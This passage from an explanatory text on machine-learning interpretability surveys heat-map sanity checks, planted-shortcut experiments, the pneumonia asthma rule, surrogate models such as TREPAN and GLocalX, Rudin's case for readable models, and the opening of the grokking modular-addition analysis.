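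SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected the network's heat maps for all 20 classes by eye. The network needed square images, so their software had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and one group of heat maps highlighted the padding. Padding the images differently strongly affected the network's output.

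The aeroplane result is better evidence than the horse result that heat maps can expose an unsuspected shortcut, because a careful search by eye had missed it. The result also combined many local explanations to support a claim about the model as a whole, though only for the kinds of image in the collection, since SpRAy can't find a strategy that none of those images triggers. A person still has to recognise what a group of heat maps means.

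### Heat maps from randomised networks

A heat map can help find shortcuts only if it depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps do by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so its heat maps should change. In a second test, they compared the heat maps of a normal network with those of one that had memorised randomly shuffled labels.

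Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its heat maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized. Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM, also failed.

Integrated gradients, and the simpler method of multiplying each input by its gradient, had mixed results. A bird's outline was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the positive and negative scores were scrambled, which a viewer could easily miss. When signs were taken into account, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero. The researchers also ran an edge detector, a filter that uses no trained model, and its pictures looked strikingly like some of the heat maps. A heat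 map may therefore look sensible merely because it traces the outlines in the photograph.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, applied the weight test to relevance propagation. Most of the method's rules failed, including the one that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used for their deep network. When a rule passes back only positive contributions, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices pushes all relevance vectors towards a single direction, so the heat map barely depends on what the last layers compute. With the α = 1, β = 0 rule, one photograph gave nearly identical heat maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

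Five of the six SpRAy researchers were among those who replied. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed that heat maps made of random noise score very well on the weight test, because one noise map doesn't resemble another. They also argued that a faithful heat map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomized, because a patch of grass that the lower layers ignore remains irrelevant. When they blurred parts of images to see which parts affected the output, guided backpropagation and several relevance propagation rules predicted the effects better than plain or integrated gradients did.

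This is a good argument against ranking methods by the weight test alone, but it does less to explain why a cat and a dog should get the same heat map. The finding about the copyright mark holds either way, because the Fisher vector classifier is not a deep network and the researchers confirmed the shortcut by erasing the mark. The padding shortcut was found with one of the suspect rules, in a deep network, but changing the padding also changed the output.

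### Planting a shortcut on purpose

Nobody could know how many shortcuts besides the copyright mark the heat maps had missed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting the shortcuts themselves. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify ten breeds of dog. In each task, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class only. For instance, they put the tag "MGH" on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

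To check whether a network relied on the shortcut, the researchers took images that lacked the signal and that the network assigned to a class other than the one paired with it. They then added the signal and measured the share of images that switched to the paired class. They considered a network to be relying on the shortcut if this share was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

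They tested four kinds of heat map with three main measures. Each measure compares two heat maps by structural similarity, a score for how alike two pictures look. They treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

- **Known shortcut:** the shortcut network's heat map for an image with the signal, against an ideal map that highlights only the signal. High is good.
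- **Unknown shortcut:** the shortcut network's heat map against a normal network's, for images without the signal. High is bad, because nothing would alert the user.
- **False alarm:** a normal network's heat map against the shortcut network's, for images with the signal. High is bad, because the normal network would look guilty too.

| Hand X-rays | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
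|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known shortcut, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Unknown shortcut, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Unknown shortcut, blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The heat maps located the tag fairly well in images that contained it, but they did not locate the blur well. The known-shortcut score for the blur was at most 0.35 in all three tasks.

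False alarms were a serious problem. The team also compared the normal networks' heat maps with the ideal map for a shortcut network. For the tag, the similarity ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, even though these networks did not use the tag. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the normal network matched the ideal shortcut map slightly better than the shortcut network did (0.76 against 0.71). So a bright patch on the tag was no evidence that the network relied on it. Guided backpropagation was best at highlighting a known tag but worst for false alarms, perhaps because it tends to trace edges and a printed tag has sharp ones.

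The unknown-shortcut scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that heat maps do not reveal a shortcut when the user has only images without it. Yet for three of the four methods, the scores for the tag were between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three tasks, roughly what they call weak similarity, so the two networks' heat maps did differ. Attributions can vary a lot between training runs of the same design, so judging whether this difference is meaningful would require the same score for pairs of normal networks. A hospital that has bought one model also has no normal version of it for comparison.

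### Testing concepts and ranking training images

The team tested two other kinds of explanation. The first, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user chooses. The user collects images with and without the concept and trains a linear probe on their activations to get a concept vector. TCAV then calculates how fast the class score rises as the activations move along that vector. In the loan network, the age direction would get a sensitivity of 0 and the margin direction would get 1.

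For the hand X-rays, the concepts were six parts of the hand and wrist that radiologists examine, plus the planted signals. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when users tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. It was poor at detecting reliance on the blur, even when users tested for it. When users tested only the six medical concepts, the results for shortcut and normal networks did not differ significantly. Methods that discover concepts without labels could in principle help, but one that cuts images into segments isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of examples.

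The second kind of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on one prediction. It estimates how much the error on a test image would change if a given training image counted for slightly more:

I(x, xᵢ) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(xᵢ)

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the error on image *x* with respect to the network's weights, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. Using *H* takes a lot of computation for a large network, so the team used a linear model trained to imitate the network. When a shortcut network was given a tagged test image, more of the top-ranked training images had tags. But the user has to choose a tagged test image first. The top-ranked images also belonged to the correct class more often, which could make a faulty network look more trustworthy.

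### Two hundred people look for the fault

Similarity scores can't show what a person would notice, so the team also recruited 200 people, of whom 51 were machine learning researchers or practitioners and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. The participants judged dog breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted shortcut, by rating how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team warned one of the two groups about possible shortcuts.

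| Median rating | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, participants did not clearly reject the shortcut models, whichever explanation they saw. With a warning, only those using TCAV did.

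The explanations still had some effect. Unwarned participants who saw heat maps or TCAV results gave the shortcut models a median rating of 3 and the normal models a 4. Those who saw ranked training images were equally cautious about both. Medians on a five-point scale are a crude measure, though, and warned participants who saw no explanation rated the shortcut models above the normal ones, which is hard to make sense of.

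*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions when given uninformative explanations than when given none.

Adebayo and colleagues' results are compatible with the discovery of the copyright mark, because their unknown-shortcut measure covers only images that lack the signal, whereas many of the horse photographs had the mark. They advise examining images that contain the signal and explaining the class it goes with. SpRAy can do this without anyone knowing what the signal is, provided the collection contains it, because it processes every image of every class. The 2022 experiments did not include such clustering, so they do not refute SpRAy. Clustering would probably not have helped much with the blur, because it barely showed up in the heat maps.

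### The reply: comparing explanations across models

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected to the similarity measures. They built a set of perfect heat maps, which highlighted a planted stripe whenever a network would use it, and a set of pure noise. The unknown-shortcut measure gave the two sets nearly the same score, 0.991 for the perfect maps and 0.996 for the noise.

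The researchers proposed the Explainer Divergence Score, which is a classifier's accuracy at telling from an explanation whether a network relies on a planted signal. For each signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, all on simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on new images and the remaining 60 networks. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

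The scores were well above that. On flat shapes, integrated gradients scored 0.80 for a small square, 0.83 for a stripe and 0.72 for noise added to the whole image. On three-dimensional shapes, all three scores were at least 0.98. Ranked training images scored between 0.68 and 0.89 across the two datasets, and a concept method scored between 0.57 and 0.74. Some heat maps showed the shortcut even for images from an unrelated class that lacked the signal, where a person would see nothing unusual.

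So explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut that people overlook, and the 2022 result should not be read as showing that the evidence is absent. But this does not give an auditor a way to find an unknown shortcut. The classifier learned from 70 networks with the same shortcut it was later used to detect, so whoever trained it had to know the shortcut already. A harder test would train the classifier on networks that rely on squares and stripes, then apply it to a network that relies on something else. The images were also far simpler than X-rays. The user study remains valid because it did not depend on the similarity measures.

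### Tests on newer models

Many image systems now build on foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images, often without labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used extensions of relevance propagation and found that shortcuts were widespread in models trained without labels. This is worrying because systems built on such models may inherit their shortcuts.

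Some recent methods don't require the user to pick an image that contains the signal. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers put a red square on training photographs of sheep but not cows. The test photographs had no squares, and the network often mistook sheep for cows. The method, which ranks training images by influence and locates the regions in them that mattered, traced the mistakes to sheep with red squares. The user can start from a visible mistake without a theory about its cause. But if the test photographs had also contained the square, as PASCAL VOC's test images contained the copyright mark, the user might have had few mistakes to start from.

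Other methods produce a list of concepts for a person to read. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model prompted to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of its top concepts was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. These wires and leads indicate that a doctor already thought the patient was ill, but they are not signs of disease. *UNBOX* (2026) looks for such cues without access to a classifier's activations or training data. It found that vision transformers relied especially heavily on the surrounding scene and on simple geometric patterns.

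*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to find shortcuts without relying on a person to suspect them first. It maps the concepts inside a vision transformer and flags those that the model uses for a class even though they rarely occur with that class in unbiased data. In a model trained on ImageNet, it found candidate shortcuts for freight cars and hummingbirds. The method still depends on someone deciding which data count as unbiased.

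Cues that people can't see remain difficult to detect. A network can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it, and may then use race as a shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares heat maps for a disease with heat maps for an attribute such as sex or race. If the two sets of maps are similar, the disease model may be using the attribute. This can work even when people can't see the cue, but only for attributes that someone has thought to check.

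Tests of heat maps have also become stricter. An expert's outline of a diseased area is a poor standard for judging a heat map if the model ignores that area. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) therefore keeps an X-ray in its benchmark only if editing the outlined area changes the model's prediction.

Most of these methods still need a person to recognise what a heat map or concept shows, and that may be getting harder. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 377 people about six vision transformers. The study used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned features. Participants clicked where a feature would appear in a new image or described the feature in words. A model trained on labelled images scored 86 on the clicking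 task, where chance is 50, while four foundation models scored between 71 and 80. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, the foundation model with the lowest clicking score.

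## A pneumonia risk model and the rules it learned

The copyright mark had nothing to do with horses, so the fault was obvious once researchers found it. A model can also be dangerous because it has learned a real pattern. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients.

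### The asthma rule

Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, as measured by AUC. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On one dataset, the neural networks reached 0.86, while logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum to a probability, reached 0.77.

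The project also tried a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls asking the project's doctors about this rule. They regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics notice breathing trouble early and seek care sooner, and hospitals usually sent those with pneumonia straight to intensive care. This worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other pneumonia patients.

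The data therefore recorded how asthmatics fared with intensive care, but the model was meant to help decide who needed to be admitted to hospital. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent asthmatics home, where their risk was much higher. Testing the model's accuracy on held-out patients could not reveal the problem, because those patients had received the same care and the rule helped to predict their outcomes.

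The team rejected the neural networks and chose logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight. They could also have repaired the networks, for instance by retraining them without asthmatics, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns about other patients, such as pregnant women, who might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. Nobody had found the asthma rule in the networks. The team assumed it was there because the rule learner had found it in the same data.

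Caruana adds that the pattern is not wrong for every purpose. An insurer estimating how many patients will survive would want to include it.

### Risk drawn as curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets. It had 46 inputs for each of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They fitted an additive model with pairwise terms:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

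Here *p* is the predicted probability of death and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one input raises or lowers the risk score, and each fᵢⱼ is a coloured grid showing the same for two inputs together. Training fits the curves first, then ranks all 1,035 pairs of inputs by how much they would improve the fit and keeps the best. It kept 10 here, so the whole model can be shown in 56 plots.

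The age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero around 70 and reaches 0.35 at 86. The graph for asthma has only two points, and the one for "yes" is lower. A doctor can delete this graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, probably for similar reasons. Neither pattern had been noticed in the 1990s project.

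| Model | AUC on the pneumonia data |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.8542 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 |

This comparison does not include the old neural networks, but they had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which puts them roughly level with the additive model. All the differences are small, and Caruana and colleagues report no additive model for the dataset on which the networks had led by 0.09.

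The curves describe the model and its data, and may misrepresent the disease. Predicted risk jumps slightly at 67, which could reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, or chance. The heart rate curve looks odd because the data contain no rates between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the records apparently entered every normal rate as 0.

Caruana warns that deleting asthma from the data would not solve the problem. The model could then learn part of the same pattern from related inputs, such as wheezing, where it would be harder to see. He recommends keeping asthma as an input and editing its curve.

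### What a single patient's explanation shows

An additive model also gives an exact local explanation, since its terms for one patient add up to the prediction. For example, consider an invented patient aged 86, with asthma and a temperature of 41.6°C. The baseline is about −2.1, age adds 0.35 and the fever adds about 1. If asthma subtracts 0.3 and the other terms cancel out, the total is −1.05, which corresponds to a 26 per cent risk of death. Without the asthma term, the risk would be 32 per cent.

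A doctor who saw asthma listed as a protective factor would probably object, so a local explanation, such as Shapley values for the neural network, could have exposed the rule. But someone would have had to pick a patient with asthma and look at the factors that lowered the risk. For a larger model of hospital readmissions, with over 4,000 terms, Caruana and colleagues list only the six terms that raised each patient's risk the most, and such a list would normally leave out a protective factor.

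As with the two-input models, one patient's scores would not have shown how the network handled other asthmatics. Intensive care was not among the 46 inputs, so no explanation in terms of those inputs could have revealed the cause of the pattern, and the doctors had to identify it.

### Growing a tree on the network's answers

The 1990s team guessed what their networks had learned from a different model trained on the same patients. It is more direct to train a readable model on the network's own answers. The result is a global surrogate, whereas LIME fits a local one. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, do this with an algorithm called TREPAN, which grows a decision tree and needs nothing from the network except answers to queries:

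1. Run the network on all the training inputs and replace their labels with its answers.
2. Start with a tree that has a single leaf, which gives every input the same answer.
3. Pick the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of inputs that end up at the leaf, and fidelity here covers only those inputs.
4. If fewer than 1,000 training inputs reach this leaf, make up the number with new ones. Draw each value at random from that variable's distribution in the training data, subject to the tests on the path to the leaf, and have the network label the results.
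5. Choose the test that best separates the network's answers, then try to improve it by adding conditions. The final test may have the form "at least *m* of these *n* conditions hold", such as two out of high fever, fast breathing and age over 80.
6. Generate more inputs for each new branch. If the network almost certainly gives at least 95 per cent of them the same answer, stop dividing that branch.
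7. Repeat from step 3 until no leaf needs dividing or the tree has 15 tests.

An ordinary decision tree has few training examples left near the bottom, while TREPAN can generate as many as it needs. But it draws feature values independently, as SHAP does, so some of the generated inputs will be unrealistic.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets and compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that builds decision trees directly from the data. Accuracy, unlike fidelity, compares a model's answers with the true labels.

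| | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller, averaging 10 tests for protein-coding DNA compared with 155 for C4.5.

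On promoters, the tree's accuracy was higher than its fidelity. The tree and the network disagreed on 14.3 per cent of sequences, and with only two classes, one of them was right each time. Given their accuracies, the tree must have been the one that was right on about 5.7 per cent of all sequences, and the network on about 8.6 per cent. The tree's correct answers on that 5.7 per cent raised its accuracy as a classifier, but they were errors in its explanation of the network.

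### A harmful rule that 99 per cent fidelity misses

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 pneumonia patients, of whom 2,500 are severely ill and the rest mildly ill. Four per cent of each group have asthma. A hypothetical network predicts high risk only for severely ill patients without asthma. A surrogate predicts high risk for all severely ill patients.

The surrogate and the network disagree only about the 100 severely ill asthmatics, so the surrogate's fidelity is 99 per cent overall but zero for those patients, whom the network would endanger.

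Accuracy doesn't help either, because the network can score higher despite its harmful rule. Suppose that both models match the recorded outcomes for 8,500 of the other 9,900 patients, and that 90 of the 100 severely ill asthmatics survived because of intensive care. The network is then correct for 8,590 patients (85.9 per cent) and the surrogate for 8,510 (85.1 per cent).

TREPAN could easily produce this surrogate. The network classifies 96 per cent of severe cases as "high risk". This exceeds the 95 per cent threshold, so after separating severe from mild cases, TREPAN stops dividing the severe branch and never tests for asthma. A stricter threshold would fix this example but produce larger trees. Reporting fidelity separately for each patient group would also reveal the problem, but only if asthmatics were one of the groups.

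### Merging local rules and reading hidden layers

*GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) builds a global explanation out of local ones, whereas TREPAN describes the whole model from the start. GLocalX begins with one if-then rule for each of many predictions, then repeatedly merges the sets of rules that cover the most similar groups of cases.

When two rules give the same answer, GLocalX loosens them. For example, it combines "deny if aged 50 or over and an office clerk" and "deny if aged 40 or over" into "deny if aged 40 or over". When rules conflict, it keeps the one with higher fidelity and narrows the other to reduce their overlap. It accepts a merger only if this does not worsen a score that rewards fidelity and penalises long rules. At the end, it discards the rules with the lowest fidelity.

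| Model imitated | GLocalX | All local rules pooled | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, income data | 91.2%, 5 rules | 88.0%, 6,838 rules | 91.7%, 1,068 rules |
| Neural network, COMPAS data | 75.9%, 3 rules | 62.7%, 1,515 rules | 78.9%, 1,014 rules |
| Random forest, COMPAS data | 87.0%, 6 rules | 65.8%, 1,515 rules | 90.6%, 452 rules |

The percentages are fidelities. Pooling the local rules worked badly on the COMPAS data, so a large collection of local explanations doesn't always make a good global one. GLocalX came close to the decision trees with far fewer rules. But it can drop a condition like "office clerk" when it merges rules, and its final filter removes whole rules, so it too could lose a rare exception for asthmatics.

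Short rule sets make mistakes easy to spot. The six rules that Setzu and colleagues print for the random forest predict that men under 45 with four or more previous offences will not reoffend. Their discussion describes the opposite pattern, so the labels are probably swapped.

TREPAN and GLocalX both ignore the inside of the network. Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, use its activations to extract a logic program, a set of rules that a standard solver can run. They demonstrate it on a small network that computes the same function as *f* in the two-input example, which is 1 when the inputs differ. The algorithm works backwards from the output:

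- The output is 0 if a certain unit in the second hidden layer is at or below −0.372. Otherwise it is 1.
- That unit is at or below −0.372 if a certain unit in the first hidden layer is either at most 0.223 or above 0.746.
- The first-layer unit is at most 0.223 when both inputs are 0, and above 0.746 when both are 1.

Trieu and Son then tested the method on artificial data with ten inputs. When the label depended on two of them, the network's accuracy was 96.3 per cent and the program's was 94 per cent. When it depended on three, the figures were 91.9 and 83.4 per cent. Judging by the extracted rules, few hidden units appeared to matter, and a new network with 10 units instead of 128 was just as accurate, at 92.1 per cent.

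Trieu and Son's measure of fidelity compares these overall accuracies rather than the answers to each case. Two models with accuracies of 91.9 and 83.4 per cent could disagree on anywhere from 8.5 to 24.7 per cent of cases. As written, the algorithm learns its top rules from the training labels rather than the network's outputs, so those rules could correct the network's mistakes instead of reproducing them. The program also grows in proportion to the network and soon becomes hard to read.

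### The case for building readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions such as bail or medical treatment, people should build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones.

Rudin's central argument is that explanations of an opaque model "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model completely, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and the user doesn't know when. A surrogate can also match the model's outputs while using different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

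She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful inputs. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If each of 130 entries has a 1 per cent chance of a typing error, 73 per cent of questionnaires will contain at least one.

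The algorithm behind the three rules minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, the method adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best set of rules can take an enormous amount of computation, and Rudin concedes that readable models often require more work and expertise. Companies also have little reason to build a model that anyone can copy. She therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid an opaque model whenever an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version of the proposal would require companies to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

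The pneumonia results support Rudin, since the most accurate model in the 2015 comparison was also one that doctors could read and edit. But her phrase "must be wrong" is too strong, because the rule "approve if income exceeds debt by more than 20" reproduces every decision of the loan network. Rudin would answer, fairly, that such a network was readable all along, but someone still had to extract the rule to learn that.

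Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning, just as people rely on human experts whose explanations don't reproduce their own reasoning. In one experiment they cite, radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with heat maps than with the opaque system alone, and better at overruling the system when it was wrong. In another, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that other experiments found no benefit or even harm.

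This is a good reason to keep using such explanations for images, where readable models are harder to build. It is less reassuring for pneumonia, because doctors scored against the recorded outcomes would have done better by accepting the asthma rule.

### A limit on short, complete explanations

Rudin's argument leaves open whether a very good model could have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that it cannot if the task is complex enough. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's output probabilities to any precision. This is stricter than high fidelity, but it covers the model's internal computation only if we count the activations as part of the output.

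Let Q(y | x) be the probability the model gives to output *y* for input *x*, and let ℓ be the length of the explanation in bits. Let C(y | x) be the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*, known as the conditional Kolmogorov complexity. Then, averaging over the inputs and correct outputs of the task,

E[−log Q(Y | X)] + E[ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y | X)] + c

where *c* is a constant that does not depend on the model. The first term is the prediction loss, which is small when the model gives high probability to the correct output.

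The inequality holds because the explanation can be used to compress the output. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and then specify the correct output with a code of about −log Q(y | x) bits, because likely outputs get short codes. The explanation and the code are together enough to produce the output, so their combined length can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. If that program has 10,000 bits and the loss is 1,000 bits, the explanation needs roughly 9,000 bits. Reducing the loss to 100 bits raises this to about 9,900.

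The bound is trivial for a model like the pneumonia network, whose only outputs are "high risk" and "low risk". A program can produce either output by containing it, so C(y | x) is never more than a small constant. The bound is informative only if the records of thousands of patients count as one input and all their outcomes as one output. Even then, randomness doesn't make explanations longer. A thousand fair coin tosses have a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but the best possible model also has a loss of 1,000 bits, and "heads and tails are equally likely" explains it completely.

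The bound also applies to readable models, because a readable model is its own complete explanation. If a task has enough predictable complexity, any model short enough to read must predict worse than the best opaque one. Rudin's claim that readable models need not be less accurate can therefore hold for some tasks but not all. The theorem doesn't identify which tasks require a loss of accuracy, because nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Suzuki and Wang suspect that producing language does, given how poorly programs wrote before large language models. The AUC table gives no sign that predicting pneumonia deaths does.

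The theorem allows short explanations that are true but incomplete. For example, "Asthma never raises this model's predicted risk" could be true without determining any of the model's predictions. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. They leave open how short an explanation can be if it is only approximately faithful.

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, study one kind of partial account, a small set of inputs that largely determines the model's answer. They score a set by the probability that two random cases with the same values for those inputs get the same answer. In the invented hospital, severity alone scores 98 per cent, and severity with asthma scores 100 per cent. Their algorithm finds a set close to the best of a given size, but if a user asked for a single input, it would return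 severity and omit asthma.

A more direct check is to change one input in every record and run the network again. Marking every patient in the invented hospital as having asthma would change all 2,400 high-risk predictions to low-risk, making the rule obvious even though it affected only 1 per cent of the surrogate's answers. Changing each of the 46 inputs in turn for all 14,199 real patients would take about 650,000 runs, which is little work for a modern computer. The check could still miss a harmful rule that shows up only when two inputs change together.

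## A network that learned to add modulo 113

TREPAN and similar methods only imitate a network's answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered almost the whole procedure that one small network uses to produce its answers. They trained the network to add modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17.

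The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind language models. It stores a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, for each possible input. An attention step mixes the embeddings of *a* and *b* in proportions that can depend on the inputs. A layer of 512 neurons processes the mixture, and a final matrix gives each of the 113 possible answers a score. The network's answer is the one with the highest score. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

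### Addition as rotation

The network places the numbers around circles. On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network mainly uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each one, it does the following:

1. The embeddings supply cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention step and the neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
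3. The final matrix compares the summed angle with the angle of each possible answer *c*, which gives cos(w(a + b − c)).

Adding up the five frequencies gives the score:

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where αₖ is the strength of frequency *k*.

In the sum 50 + 80 at frequency 14, the number 50 is 22/113 of a turn round the circle and 80 is 103/113 of a turn, ignoring whole turns. These add up to 125/113, or one full turn and 12/113. The answer modulo 113, which is 17, is also at 12/113, because 14 × 17 = 238 = 2 × 113 + 12.

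For c = 17, a + b − c is 113, so the cosine at every frequency is cos(2πk), which equals 1 for any whole number *k*. For every other answer, all five cosines are below 1. The table shows the terms for four answers, with every αₖ set to 1.

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
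| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

Frequency 14 alone barely separates 17 from 25, but frequencies 35 and 52 greatly lower the score of 25. After 17, the highest-scoring answers are 1 and 33, both at 2.59.

A local explanation in terms of the inputs would contain none of this. Suppose a network adds perfectly, its inputs are drawn uniformly, and the output being explained is the probability it gives to 17. Knowing only that *a* is 50 leaves all 113 answers equally likely, as does knowing only *b*. The expected output therefore stays at 1/113 until both inputs are known, then rises to 1, so each input gets a Shapley value of ½(1 − 1/113), or about 0.496. Every other sum gives the same two scores, and so would a lookup table of all 12,769 answers. The inputs of the two-input model *f*, which is addition modulo 2, also got equal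 credit.

### Evidence from weights, ablations and training

Nanda and colleagues first looked for sine and cosine waves in the network's weights. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were prominent in the embeddings, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five. The matrix that turns neuron activations into scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size. The researchers measured the activations along the ten matching directions and found the cosines and sines of w(a + b), which explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance. The full formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the scores.

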